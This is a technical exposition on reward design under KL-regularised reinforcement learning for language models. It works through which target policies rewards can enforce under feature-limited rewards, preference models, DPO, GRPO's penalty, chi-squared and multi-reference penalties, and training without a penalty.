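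The condition is the KL version of Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, who start from an observed policy and ask whether a reward that ignores actions could have produced it. Their entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so actions with the same consequences must be equally likely. With other references, those actions keep the relative probabilities the reference gave them. When the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which minimises the reward's dependence on the action in the least-squares sense. A developer could use the result to find where a reward based only on the state would nearly suffice and where the reward has to depend on the action.

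For text, a state-only reward on the finished text can enforce any target with the right support, because the state after each token includes that token and so different tokens always lead to different states. The restriction returns if the developer computes the reward from less than the full record. For example, a coding agent's reward may depend only on the final contents of the files. If the agent can make the same last edit by hand or with a script, the odds between the two methods stay the same as under the reference policy.

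### Unseen history and unreachable states

If the reward, the reference and the transitions all depend only on the current state, then so do V and the optimum. Such a reward cannot enforce a target that acts differently in the same state depending on how it got there. For example, it cannot make a robot inspect a room on its first visit but not on its second if the state is the same on both visits. To enforce that target, the developer has to add the rooms already visited to the state and let the reward depend on them.

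The missing history can include the time step. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Cao and colleagues let the reward change from step to step, and the formula works as before. They warn that a given policy may not have a reward that stays the same over time. Suppose an agent faces the same choice twice, and its first decision does not affect the second. A reward that doesn't change produces the same probabilities both times, so it cannot enforce a target that picks one option with probability 0.8 the first time and 0.5 the second.

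The states in which training runs start also limit what a reward can enforce. When the target and the reference have the same support in every state, they can reach exactly the same states. The formula also assigns rewards to states that neither can reach, but those rewards have no effect on J. Suppose the reference never deletes a database, and the developer wants the agent to report any deletion immediately. No reward can enforce this part of the target unless some training runs start after a deletion or something else in the environment causes one. In theory, this problem does not affect states that the reference reaches only rarely, just as it does not affect rarely drawn prompts.

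## Rewards and policies limited to what a model can express

Every target with the right support has a reward that enforces it, but the developer may be unable to express that reward. Hand-written rewards usually add up a few measurable properties, such as length and correct formatting. Reward models can express more, but they are limited too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a linear head, a final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into one number. If the developer trains only the head, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

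### Rewards built from features

Let φ₁ to φ_d be the features, which are fixed functions of the prompt and the answer. The developer chooses only the weights:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

By the inverse formula, the rewards that enforce a target are β times its log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt. A weighted sum of the features can therefore enforce a target with the right support if and only if, on that support,

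log [π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = v₁φ₁(x, y) + … + v_dφ_d(x, y) + c(x)

for some numbers v and some function c of the prompt. The weights of the reward are then β times v.

Suppose that length is the only feature and that the answers A, B and C in the running example have lengths 1, 2 and 3. The log-ratio must then change by the same amount from A to B as from B to C:

| Target | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | Log-ratio of C | Step from A to B | Step from B to C |
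|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | −1.504 | 1.204 | 3.912 | 2.708 | 2.708 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | −1.099 | 0.799 | 3.912 | 1.897 | 3.114 |

The first target passes, and a reward of 0.271 per unit of length enforces it at β = 0.1. The second target fails, although it has full support and only swaps the probabilities of A and B.

With this reference, equal steps mean that the square of B's probability is 0.9 times the product of A's and C's probabilities. The policies that meet this condition form a curve in the triangle of possible policies, running from the "always A" corner to the "always C" corner. Each further independent feature adds one dimension to the set of enforceable targets. With three answers, adding a second feature such as "is B" makes every full-support target enforceable.

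The constant can differ between prompts, but the weights must be the same for all of them. Suppose the developer wants the first target on one prompt and no change on a second prompt, where the reference is already (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The first prompt requires a length weight of 0.271 and the second requires zero. Using 0.271 on both would raise C's probability on the second prompt to 0.96. A feature equal to the length on the first prompt and to zero on the second would produce both targets, but to define it the developer has to know that the prompts need different treatment.

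### The closest policy that length can produce

The failed target (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) has an average length of 2.2. Raising the weight on length always raises the average length of the optimum, so exactly one weight gives an average of 2.2. That weight is about 0.255 at β = 0.1, and its optimum is about (0.244, 0.312, 0.444).

Dymetman proves that the policy whose feature averages match the target's is closest to the target in one sense and closest to the reference in another. First, among all policies that a reward for length can enforce, it has the smallest KL(π_T‖π), here 0.0325 nats. A developer would find the same policy by fitting the length weight to samples from the target by maximum likelihood. Second, among all policies with an average length of 2.2, including those that a reward for length cannot enforce, it has the smallest divergence from the reference, 1.7536 nats. The target's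 divergence from the reference is 1.7861 nats. This is 0.0325 more because it equals the target's divergence from the matching policy plus the matching policy's divergence from the reference.

A developer who can measure only the target's average length can therefore find this policy. But two policies with a small divergence can still differ in an important way. The target gives A more often than B, and the closest reachable policy reverses that order.

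### Rewards learned from comparisons

Many rewards come from people's choices between pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also uses, can be written as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]))

The reward gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first answer. Putting this gap into the tilted policy raises the preference odds to the power 1/β:

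π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × (preference odds)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, that power is 10. To produce the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), people would have to prefer B to A and C to B 56.7% of the time each, and C to A 63.2% of the time. These weak preferences would raise C from 1% to 50%. If 90% of people preferred C to B, the odds of C over B would be multiplied by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. At β = 1, people would have to prefer B to A, and C to B, almost 94% of the time to produce the same target.

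The model also ties the preferences for different pairs together in a way that real preferences need not follow. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), people prefer a first answer to a second 60% of the time and the second to a third 70% of the time. Under the model, they must then prefer the first to the third about 77.8% of the time, because the odds multiply.

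### Unanimous preferences

Suppose everyone prefers C to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger reward gap always makes these preferences more likely, so no finite gap fits best and the fitted gap grows without limit. With an infinite gap, the optimal policy gives B zero probability, however large the KL coefficient β is. DPO fits the same model, using β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference as the reward, so it also pushes the ratio of B's probability to C's towards zero at every β. In practice, the resulting policy depends on when training stops.

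Small samples often look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer C, three independent comparisons will all favour C about half the time.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and co-authors proposed in 2023, avoids the infinite gap by changing what the model fits. Shi and colleagues write the loss of its online version, which samples pairs from the current policy, as a squared error. For each pair, the loss compares the gap in β times the log-ratio with half the difference between the two preference probabilities. The target gap is therefore 0.5 for a unanimous preference and zero for an even split. For a single pair at β = 0.1, a unanimous preference multiplies the odds by exp(5), about 148, and a larger β reduces that factor, as it should.

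If people unanimously rank C above B and B above A, the target reward gap is 0.5 for each of the three pairs. No reward can match all three targets, because the gap between C and A must equal the sum of the other two. With the pairs weighted equally, the best fit is a reward of 0 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for C. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.08, 0.22 and 0.70, so it still produces all three answers.

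### Cyclic preferences

A group of people can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose each of these preferences holds two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward would then have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, each by log 2. These gaps add up to 2.08, but reward gaps around a loop always add up to zero, so no reward matches the preferences. If the data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, and training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

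A developer can still choose a policy in response to such preferences, for example by rewarding each answer with its win rate, the probability that a person prefers it to an answer from a fixed opponent. If the opponent is the reference policy, A wins 51.3% of the time, B 35.2% and C 63.5%, counting a comparison between identical answers as half a win. At β = 0.1, these rewards produce a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.946, 0.019 and 0.035. Every win rate lies between 0 and 1, so these rewards also stay finite when everyone prefers the same answer. Zhang and Ranganath show that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses the logarithm of the odds of winning, which becomes infinite when a win is certain.

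Zhang and Ranganath prove that without a KL penalty, all opponents lead to the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds. If it doesn't hold, different opponents can lead to different optima. In Nash learning from human feedback, the opponent also adapts, so two policies each try to beat the other. For the balanced cycle with no KL penalty, the only equilibrium is for both policies to give each answer a third of the time.

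This equilibrium has full support, so a reward enforces it. At β = 0.1 the log-ratio reward is −0.099 for A, 0.131 for B and 0.351 for C. It gives C more than B, although people prefer B to C, because it has to offset the reference policy's bias towards A and, to a lesser extent, B. So although no reward can describe cyclic preferences, a reward can still produce a policy chosen in light of them.

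If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to always give that answer, and no finite reward can enforce that policy. Nash learning from human feedback adds a KL penalty for both players. Each player's best response is then a tilted policy in which an answer's reward is its win rate against the other player, so a finite reward can enforce the equilibrium.

### Limited policy classes

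A network may also be unable to represent the optimum, the tilted policy π*, even when the reward is exactly right. The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) still holds for every policy π the network can represent, so the best of these policies is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*).

This divergence, KL(π‖π*), is the reverse of the one that matching averages minimises, KL(π*‖π). Suppose the developer has the correct reward for (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), but the network can only produce policies that a reward for length could enforce. The policy that minimises KL(π‖π*) is then about (0.239, 0.311, 0.450), slightly different from the (0.244, 0.312, 0.444) found by matching the average length. The difference can be much larger when the tilted policy favours several answers that the network cannot favour together. Minimising KL(π‖π*) then tends to select one of them and drop the others, because it penalises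 a policy more heavily for giving answers that π* rarely gives than for omitting answers that π* often gives.

No reward can make a limited network produce a target outside its class. For a target inside the class, more rewards work than when every policy is available, because the target only has to be the closest member of the class to the tilted policy. In the length-limited class at β = 0.1, for example, a reward of 0.472 for C and nothing for A or B makes (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) the best policy. Without the limit, the best policy for the same reward is about (0.426, 0.043, 0.531). The target is optimal only because the network cannot raise C without also raising B relative to A, so a more capable network trained on the same reward would move away from it.

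*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes when two rewards lead to the same best policy, for policies close to the reference. Changing a parameter of the network changes the log-probabilities of the answers in a pattern particular to that parameter. When β is large, two rewards lead to the same best policy, to a good approximation, if and only if they have the same covariance with every such pattern under the reference.

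A limited class can also have more than one best policy, since the halfway point between two members may lie outside it. Suppose that two answers earn 1 and a third earns 0, the reference gives each a third of the time, and the network can only produce policies proportional to (eᵘ, e⁻ᵘ, 1). Raising the first answer's probability relative to the third's then lowers the second's by the same factor. At β = 0.1 there are two optima, one for each good answer, and each gives its answer almost always. Both have a J of about 0.890. The tilted policy splits its probability between the two good answers and reaches 0.959.

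### Simple rewards that need complicated policies

Language models choose one token at a time, which can make a simple reward hard to optimise exactly. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) consider rewards that are linear in features of the whole response. The log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy is then linear in the same features, plus a constant for each prompt. They note that this policy may still have no explicit formula for the probability of each token.

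A two-token example shows how the difficulty arises. The first token is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely under the reference policy, and the second is "yes" or "no". The reference policy gives "yes" probability 0.1 after a 1 or a 3 and probability 0.5 after a 2. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", whatever the first token is.

At β = 0.1 the optimal first-token probabilities are about (0.143, 0.714, 0.143). The number 2 is five times as likely as either of the others because "yes" is five times as likely to follow it under the reference. If the network's log-ratio for the first token must be linear in the number, it can rise or fall from 1 to 3 but cannot peak at 2. The best such policy leaves the first token at one third each and adjusts only the second, which lowers J by about 0.031 from its optimum. Although the reward ignores the first token, the optimal policy for that token has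 to encode what the reference tends to write next.

Shi and colleagues construct a more general two-token task. The first token's log-ratio contains that token's part of the reward plus the logarithm of an average over the reference's possible second tokens. They choose the reference so that this average depends on every feature of the first token, even though the first token's part of the reward depends on only a few. They conclude that a policy is more likely than a reward model to be too simple for its task.

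### Reward-first training and DPO

The distinction matters when a developer chooses between two ways of learning from comparisons. Reward-first training fits a reward model and then maximises J with it, while DPO fits the policy directly. With unrestricted rewards and policies they have the same optimum, as Theorem 1 of the DPO paper implies. Shi and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and work out what happens when one of the two model classes is too small:

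| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | Reward-first training finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; reward-first training can do worse |
| No | No | The methods tie if the two classes match; otherwise either can do better |

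The reward and policy classes match when the rewards the reward model can express are exactly β times the log-ratios the policy can express, up to additive constants.

The case with two good answers and policies proportional to (eᵘ, e⁻ᵘ, 1) comes from their proof for the second row. Comparing the first good answer with the bad one pushes u up, and comparing the second with the bad one pushes it down. If all pairs count equally, these effects cancel and DPO leaves the policy at the reference, where J is 0.667 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.890 for reward-first training. For the third row, they restrict the reward model instead of the policy, requiring the bad answer's reward to be the average of the two good answers' rewards. The fitted reward is then the same for all three answers, so this time reward-first training stays at the reference.

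A larger reward class does not always help when the policy class is also too small. In one of the paper's examples for the last row, the reward model fits the comparisons better than any reward that DPO can express, but its reward gaps are twice the true size. The resulting policy drifts too far from the reference and has a lower J than DPO's. Online DPO, which draws new comparisons from the current policy, can beat both methods when the classes match, but it does not always close the gap in the second row.

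Shi and colleagues tested these cases with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and head. The results agreed with the second and third rows, though they acknowledge that the models were small. It is less clear which row describes current practice. Their two-token task suggests that policies are more often inadequate, but they also cite an early system that used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion.

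Even when both classes are large enough, reward-first training and DPO can perform differently when data is limited. Shi and colleagues study a version of the two-token task with d features, of which k matter to the reward. They prove that a practical reward-fitting method has error at most of order √(k log d / n) after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. These bounds favour reward-first training only while n is below roughly d²/(k log d), which is about 14,000 comparisons for d = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants. A second method of fitting the reward keeps the advantage for larger n but is hard to compute.

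Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can produce a policy worse than the one it starts from. They prove that DPO selects, from the rewards that the policy class can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair of responses weighted by its number of comparisons. The weights do not matter if the class can express the true reward, but otherwise the result depends on how many comparisons the developer collected for each pair.

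Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference and the same policies proportional to (eᵘ, e⁻ᵘ, 1). If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises u because people prefer the first. This also lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. At β = 1 the policy ends at about (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. The best policy in the class nearly swaps the first two probabilities, at about (0.09, 0.67, 0.24), and has an average reward of 2.42. More data of the same kind would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

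Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty discourages adjustments that would change the best policy in the class, so the numbers can represent the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. They prove that with unlimited data and a large enough β, AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to the best policy in the class.

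In tests of AuxDPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, before preference training. After training on a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did better than IPO in most comparisons, though not for a 1-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark. The tests did not include reward-first training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from closing the gap that the theory describes.

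## Changing or removing the KL penalty

The results so far assume that the objective subtracts β KL(π‖π_ref), with one fixed reference. Developers sometimes cap the divergence instead of penalising it, measure it differently, replace the reference during training, or drop the penalty. Each change alters which targets a reward can enforce, and often which reward a given target needs.

### A hard limit on the divergence

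*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) formulates the problem as maximising the average reward over all policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most a budget δ. A reward can then make a full-support target the only optimum if and only if the target's divergence equals δ. In the running example, δ must be 2.016 nats.

The triangle of policies shows why. The policies within the budget form a rounded region around the reference, and policies with the same average reward lie on a straight line. Maximising the reward means sliding that line towards higher rewards until it is about to leave the region. It last touches the region on the boundary, so a target strictly inside is never the only optimum. Because the boundary is curved, a line that touches it at a full-support target touches it nowhere else. Dymetman describes the same contact between a region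 of bounded divergence and a slice of policies with equal average reward.

The algebra takes one line. If the reward is the target's log-ratio, any policy π earns on average

KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_T)

The first term is at most δ and the second is zero only for the target, which earns exactly δ.

Any positive multiple of the log-ratio works equally well, so the limit on the reward's size no longer matters, but the budget has to be right for the target. With the right budget, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C enforce (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and so do rewards of 0, 5 and 10. With the same rewards, a budget of 1 nat gives about (0.40, 0.32, 0.28) and a budget of 3 nats gives (0.08, 0.22, 0.70).

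A budget can also enforce a few targets that give some answers zero probability, which no finite reward can do under the penalty. "Always C" has a divergence of 4.605 nats, so with a budget of at least 4.605 nats, rewarding only C makes it the only optimum. With a budget of exactly log 10, or 2.303 nats, equal rewards for B and C enforce (0, 0.9, 0.1), the only policy within the budget that never gives A. A target such as (0, 0.5, 0.5) still cannot be enforced. If B and C have equal rewards, it ties with other policies. If their rewards differ, the policy can do better by giving A a little probability and using the divergence this frees to give more probability to whichever of B and C has the higher reward.

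Ziegler and colleagues' adjustable β imposes a KL budget. Lambert gives the rule in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. It compares the measured divergence with the chosen value and raises or lowers β by at most 2% per update. If this holds the divergence at 2.016 nats and training finds the optimum, the resulting policy depends on the rewards only through their proportions.

Best-of-N sampling comes close to the same optimum without training. It draws N responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that for long responses with independent tokens, the result approaches the budgeted optimum when N is e raised to the total budget in nats. For a budget of 2.5 nats, that is about 12 samples. The 2026 paper raises the question of whether this still holds when each token depends on earlier ones.

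### Reversing the divergence

The penalty can also measure the divergence in the other order, as β KL(π_ref‖π). Many papers call this forward KL and the usual penalty reverse KL. At an optimum with full support, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not change the objective, so its derivative with respect to π(y) is the same number λ for every answer:

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ

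The reward for a target is therefore

r(y) = λ − β π_ref(y)/π_T(y)

The objective is strictly concave on the reference's support, so this condition gives the only optimum when the reference has full support. At β = 0.1, with λ chosen to make A's reward zero, the required rewards in the example are 0.420 for B and 0.448 for C.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) divided by (λ − r(y))/β. This formula gives zero probability to every answer outside the reference's support, except one whose reward is exactly λ. It doesn't cover that case because it becomes zero divided by zero.

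If the penalty is KL(π_ref‖π), the target can include an answer that the reference never gives, which no reward can achieve under the usual KL(π‖π_ref). Suppose the reference gives answers A, B and C probabilities of (0.91, 0.09, 0). KL(π_ref‖π) has no term for C, so giving C some probability increases the penalty only by taking probability from A and B. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.425 and 0.455, the only optimum is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). With the other rewards fixed, C gets no probability until its reward passes about 0.436.

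A target can include at most one new answer in this way. If it gave two new answers positive probability, both would need a reward of λ, and shifting probability between them would leave the objective unchanged, so the target would not be the only optimum. The target must also keep every answer in the reference's support, because dropping one makes the penalty infinite. With finitely many answers, the enforceable targets are those whose support is the reference's support plus at most one other answer.

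The reversed penalty limits much more strongly how far an answer's probability can fall. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can fall below β/(β + 1) of its reference probability, which is one-eleventh at β = 0.1. Suppressing mistakes therefore requires much larger rewards. To make C 99% likely in the original example, a developer who rewards only C needs a reward of 9.9, compared with 0.92 under the usual penalty. Each further tenfold reduction in the error rate multiplies the required reward by about ten, instead of adding 0.23.

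### The penalty that GRPO applies

GRPO estimates its penalty with the k3 estimator, which assigns each sampled token the value u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π. The average of this value under π is KL(π‖π_ref), so the penalty looks like the usual one, and Dymetman describes GRPO as optimising exactly J.

GRPO's penalty estimates KL(π‖π_ref), but its updates follow the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). This happens because GRPO differentiates the penalty while treating the samples as fixed, which ignores how a change in the policy changes the probability of sampling each token. The derivative of the penalty with respect to π(y) is 1/π(y) − π_ref(y)/π(y)². Averaging over samples from the current policy multiplies this by π(y), which leaves 1 − π_ref(y)/π(y). The 1 has no effect because the probabilities must sum to one, and −π_ref(y)/π(y) is the derivative of KL(π_ref‖π).

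Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, trace the mismatch to a missing importance weight, which is the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that drew it. Even when the two policies coincide and the weight is 1, its derivative is not zero, so omitting it changes the gradient. Including it restores the gradient of the usual penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also distinguishes the penalty that GRPO effectively applies from a "direct" KL penalty, which it treats as a modification of the algorithm.

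A developer who computes the log-ratio reward but trains with the uncorrected penalty therefore trains towards the wrong policy. If we ignore GRPO's reward standardisation and treat each answer as one token, the optimal policy for the reward (−0.150, 0.120, 0.391) is about (0.17, 0.03, 0.80) instead of the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence squares the differences between the two policies:

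χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ [π(y) − π_ref(y)]² / π_ref(y)

With β times this as the penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max{0, (r(y) − λ)/(2β)}

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer whose reward is below λ gets exactly zero. The usual KL penalty prevents this because its slope is infinite at zero. The slope of the chi-squared penalty is finite there, and a large enough difference in reward outweighs it.

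With finitely many answers, a reward can therefore enforce any target whose support lies inside the reference's. The reward for each answer that the target gives is 2βπ_T/π_ref plus a constant, and excluded answers can have any reward up to that constant. Here are the three penalties at β = 0.1, with A's reward set to zero:

| Penalty | B's reward for the target | C's reward for the target | Reward for C alone that makes it 99% likely | Reward for C alone that makes it certain |
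|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.271 | 0.542 | 0.92 | None |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.420 | 0.448 | 9.9 | None |
| χ²(π‖π_ref) | 0.622 | 9.956 | 19.8 | 20 |

A chi-squared penalty allows exact zeros but requires large rewards when the wanted answer is rare. The reward depends on the ratio of probabilities rather than its logarithm, so C's fiftyfold increase requires a reward of nearly 10. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the example's target needs a β of about 0.01 or less. According to the paper on multiple references, Huang and co-authors used KL and chi-squared as regularisers in 2024. Adding the usual KL penalty to a chi-squared one restores the infinite slope at zero probability, so the optimum of the sum has no exact zeros within the reference's support.

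### Several references

A developer may want to stay close to several models at once, for example one trained on code and another on conversation. The penalty is then a weighted sum of divergences, β Σ αᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ), with weights that add up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that this is equivalent to a single penalty whose reference is the weighted geometric mean of the models:

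π_eff(y) = Π πᵢ(y)^αᵢ / F

F rescales the products to sum to one. The sum of divergences differs from KL(π‖π_eff) only by the constant −log F, so all the earlier results apply with π_eff as the reference.

If any one model gives an answer probability zero, the product is zero and π_eff cannot produce that answer. Suppose the second model is (0.10, 0, 0.90). B has probability zero under π_eff, so no reward can enforce (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), however small the second model's weight. If the second model is instead (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and the weights are equal, π_eff is about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). Enforcing the target then takes a reward range of only 0.092, down from 0.542, because the second model already gives C a high probability.

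If the penalty uses the reversed divergence, the effective reference is the ordinary weighted average of the models' distributions. Its support is the union of theirs, so it includes any answer that has positive probability under at least one model.

### Resetting the reference

Some methods make the latest policy the new reference and continue training. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), for example, each phase penalises divergence from the policy at the start of that phase, so the phase's optimum is a tilt of that policy. After K phases with exact optimisation, the tilts multiply and the rewards add up:

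π_K(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([r₁(y) + … + r_K(y)]/β)

If each round's reward has a range of R, the total log-ratio after K rounds can have a spread of up to KR/β. The example's spread is 5.416, slightly more than the limit of 5 for one round at β = 0.2 and R = 1. Two rounds, each using rewards of 0, 0.271 and 0.542, reach the target. The earlier 500-token target, with a spread of about 100, needs 11 rounds at β = 0.1.

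Resets also get around the restriction on pass/fail rewards, provided the checker changes between rounds. At β = 0.369, a pass multiplies an answer's weight by 15. Suppose the checker passes B and C in the first round and only C in the second. The weights of A, B and C become 0.9, 0.09 × 15 and 0.01 × 15², or 0.9, 1.35 and 2.25, which rescale to exactly (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

The developer has to stop after a planned number of rounds, because further rounds with the same reward push the policy past the target.

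Zhang and colleagues periodically update the reference policy so that the trained policy can move well away from its starting point while the KL penalty still limits how far it moves in each stage. Their method scored 52% on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. They also changed the loss and the clipping rule, so the result does not isolate the effect of updating the reference.

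### Rewards without a penalty

Without any penalty, the objective is the average reward, which is linear in the policy. If one answer has the highest reward, the only optimal policy always gives that answer. If several answers tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal. The enforceable targets are therefore exactly the policies that always give one answer. These are among the policies that the KL penalty rules out when the reference has full support.

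The same holds for tasks with many steps when the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the full set of optima for some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state and the set contains exactly the policies that keep to those lists. So without a KL penalty, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimum. The log-ratio reward makes it the only optimum if there is a KL penalty and the reference policy uses all three moves.

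Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which sets of deterministic policies a reward can single out. A reward of 1 whenever the agent takes a given deterministic policy's action, and 0 otherwise, singles out that policy, except for its actions in states that the agent never reaches.

Sets of acceptable policies are harder to enforce than single policies. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the developer accepts any policy that picks different actions in the two states. In the environment that Abel and colleagues use, any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Similarly, no reward can enforce "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because the reward at one square cannot depend on the direction chosen at another.

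Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which the acceptable policies must score higher than all others but need not tie with each other. This makes some additional sets expressible. For both versions, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in a single action. If the reward can take only a finite list of values, a variant of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. In tests on small environments with randomly chosen sets, some sets were inexpressible under almost every setting, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

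Under the KL penalty, each reward has only one optimal policy, so no reward makes exactly two policies optimal. A developer with a set of target policies therefore has to choose one of them before specifying a reward.

### The cost of changing an existing reward

Often a reward already exists and the designer wants to change it as little as possible. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study an agent that picks some deterministic policy scoring within ε of the best under the new reward. The designer wants every such policy to avoid a list of forbidden actions. The designer also wants the new reward to be close to the old one in Euclidean distance, and the agent to score well under the old reward.

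When actions do not affect later states, the designer makes the smallest change by lowering any reward above a threshold to that threshold and raising the best permitted action's reward above it by the required gap. Suppose there is one state, a forbidden action earns 1, the best permitted action earns 0.6, and the required gap is 0.1. The designer lowers the first reward to 0.75 and raises the second to 0.85, a change of about 0.35 in Euclidean distance.

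When actions affect later states, finding the optimal change is NP-hard, and so is approximating it within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state–action pairs. Earlier work found that forcing one given policy is tractable, at least when every policy visits every state. The difficulty comes from choosing among the permitted policies, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

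Banihashem and colleagues bound a combined objective, the size of the reward change plus the weighted loss of performance, using the gap in score between the best policy and the best permitted one. The upper bound can be very loose if some state is rarely visited. They also propose a local search that starts from the best permitted policy and looks for alternatives that lower this objective. In a small navigation task where the agent must keep off the grass, the search lowered it from 9.46 to 7.92 by sending the agent to a different goal.

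Forcing one given policy is still easy under the KL penalty. The rewards that enforce it are the log-ratio reward plus free constants, so finding the one nearest to the existing reward is a least-squares problem. For example, if the existing reward is 1 for C and 0 for A and B, the nearest reward that enforces (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) at β = 0.1 is about (0.063, 0.333, 0.604), at a distance of 0.52.

### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

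Developers of reasoning models have largely stopped using the KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. However, the open-instruct training code still has a fixed β of 0.05, although one of its public runs used zero.

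Lambert gives two reasons for the shift. First, checkers are much harder to exploit than learned reward models, so there is less need to stay near the original model's text. Second, when agents take 20 or more turns, a more pressing problem is that the policy being trained drifts away from the copy that generates the text, partly because the two run on different software. Newer methods therefore limit that gap. For example, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization ignores tokens when its estimate of the divergence between the two policies is too large.

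These limits apply to each update, not to the total distance from the original model. They work like a reference policy that changes with every batch, so the trained policy can keep moving as long as some answers receive more reward than others. They do not make a randomised target policy the unique optimum.

Without the KL penalty, every policy that is always right gets the same score under a right-or-wrong reward. For example, if answers B and C are both right, then policies that give A, B and C with probabilities (0, 0.9, 0.1), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1) all score 1. The policy that training produces depends on the starting model, the samples, the update rule and when the developer stops.

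There is some evidence that training favours policies close to the original model. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and co-authors which found that, among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those with less KL divergence from the original model than supervised training produces. These policies are not necessarily the closest possible, though. Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning improved a model's first attempts but reduced the number of problems it solved in many attempts, sometimes to below the original model's level. The always-right policy closest to the original model would keep the right answers in their original proportions, and so would not lose any.

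A very weak penalty may not preserve variety either, if the network cannot represent the optimum. Dymetman trained a small model to write three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, with a reward of 1 when the first and last tokens matched. The model's last token could depend only on the middle one, so it could not represent the original policy restricted to valid sequences. That restricted policy puts about half its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. The trained model put 97% on those three at β = 0.2, and 97% on one sequence at β = 0.1. Its total variation distance from the restricted policy (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) eventually settled near 0.67, although the model could represent a policy at a distance of about 0.37.

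## Whether training reaches the target

A reward that enforces a target makes the target the best policy, but training still has to find that policy by sampling answers and making small updates. Training can stop early, never sample a rare answer, or settle on a policy that scores almost as well.

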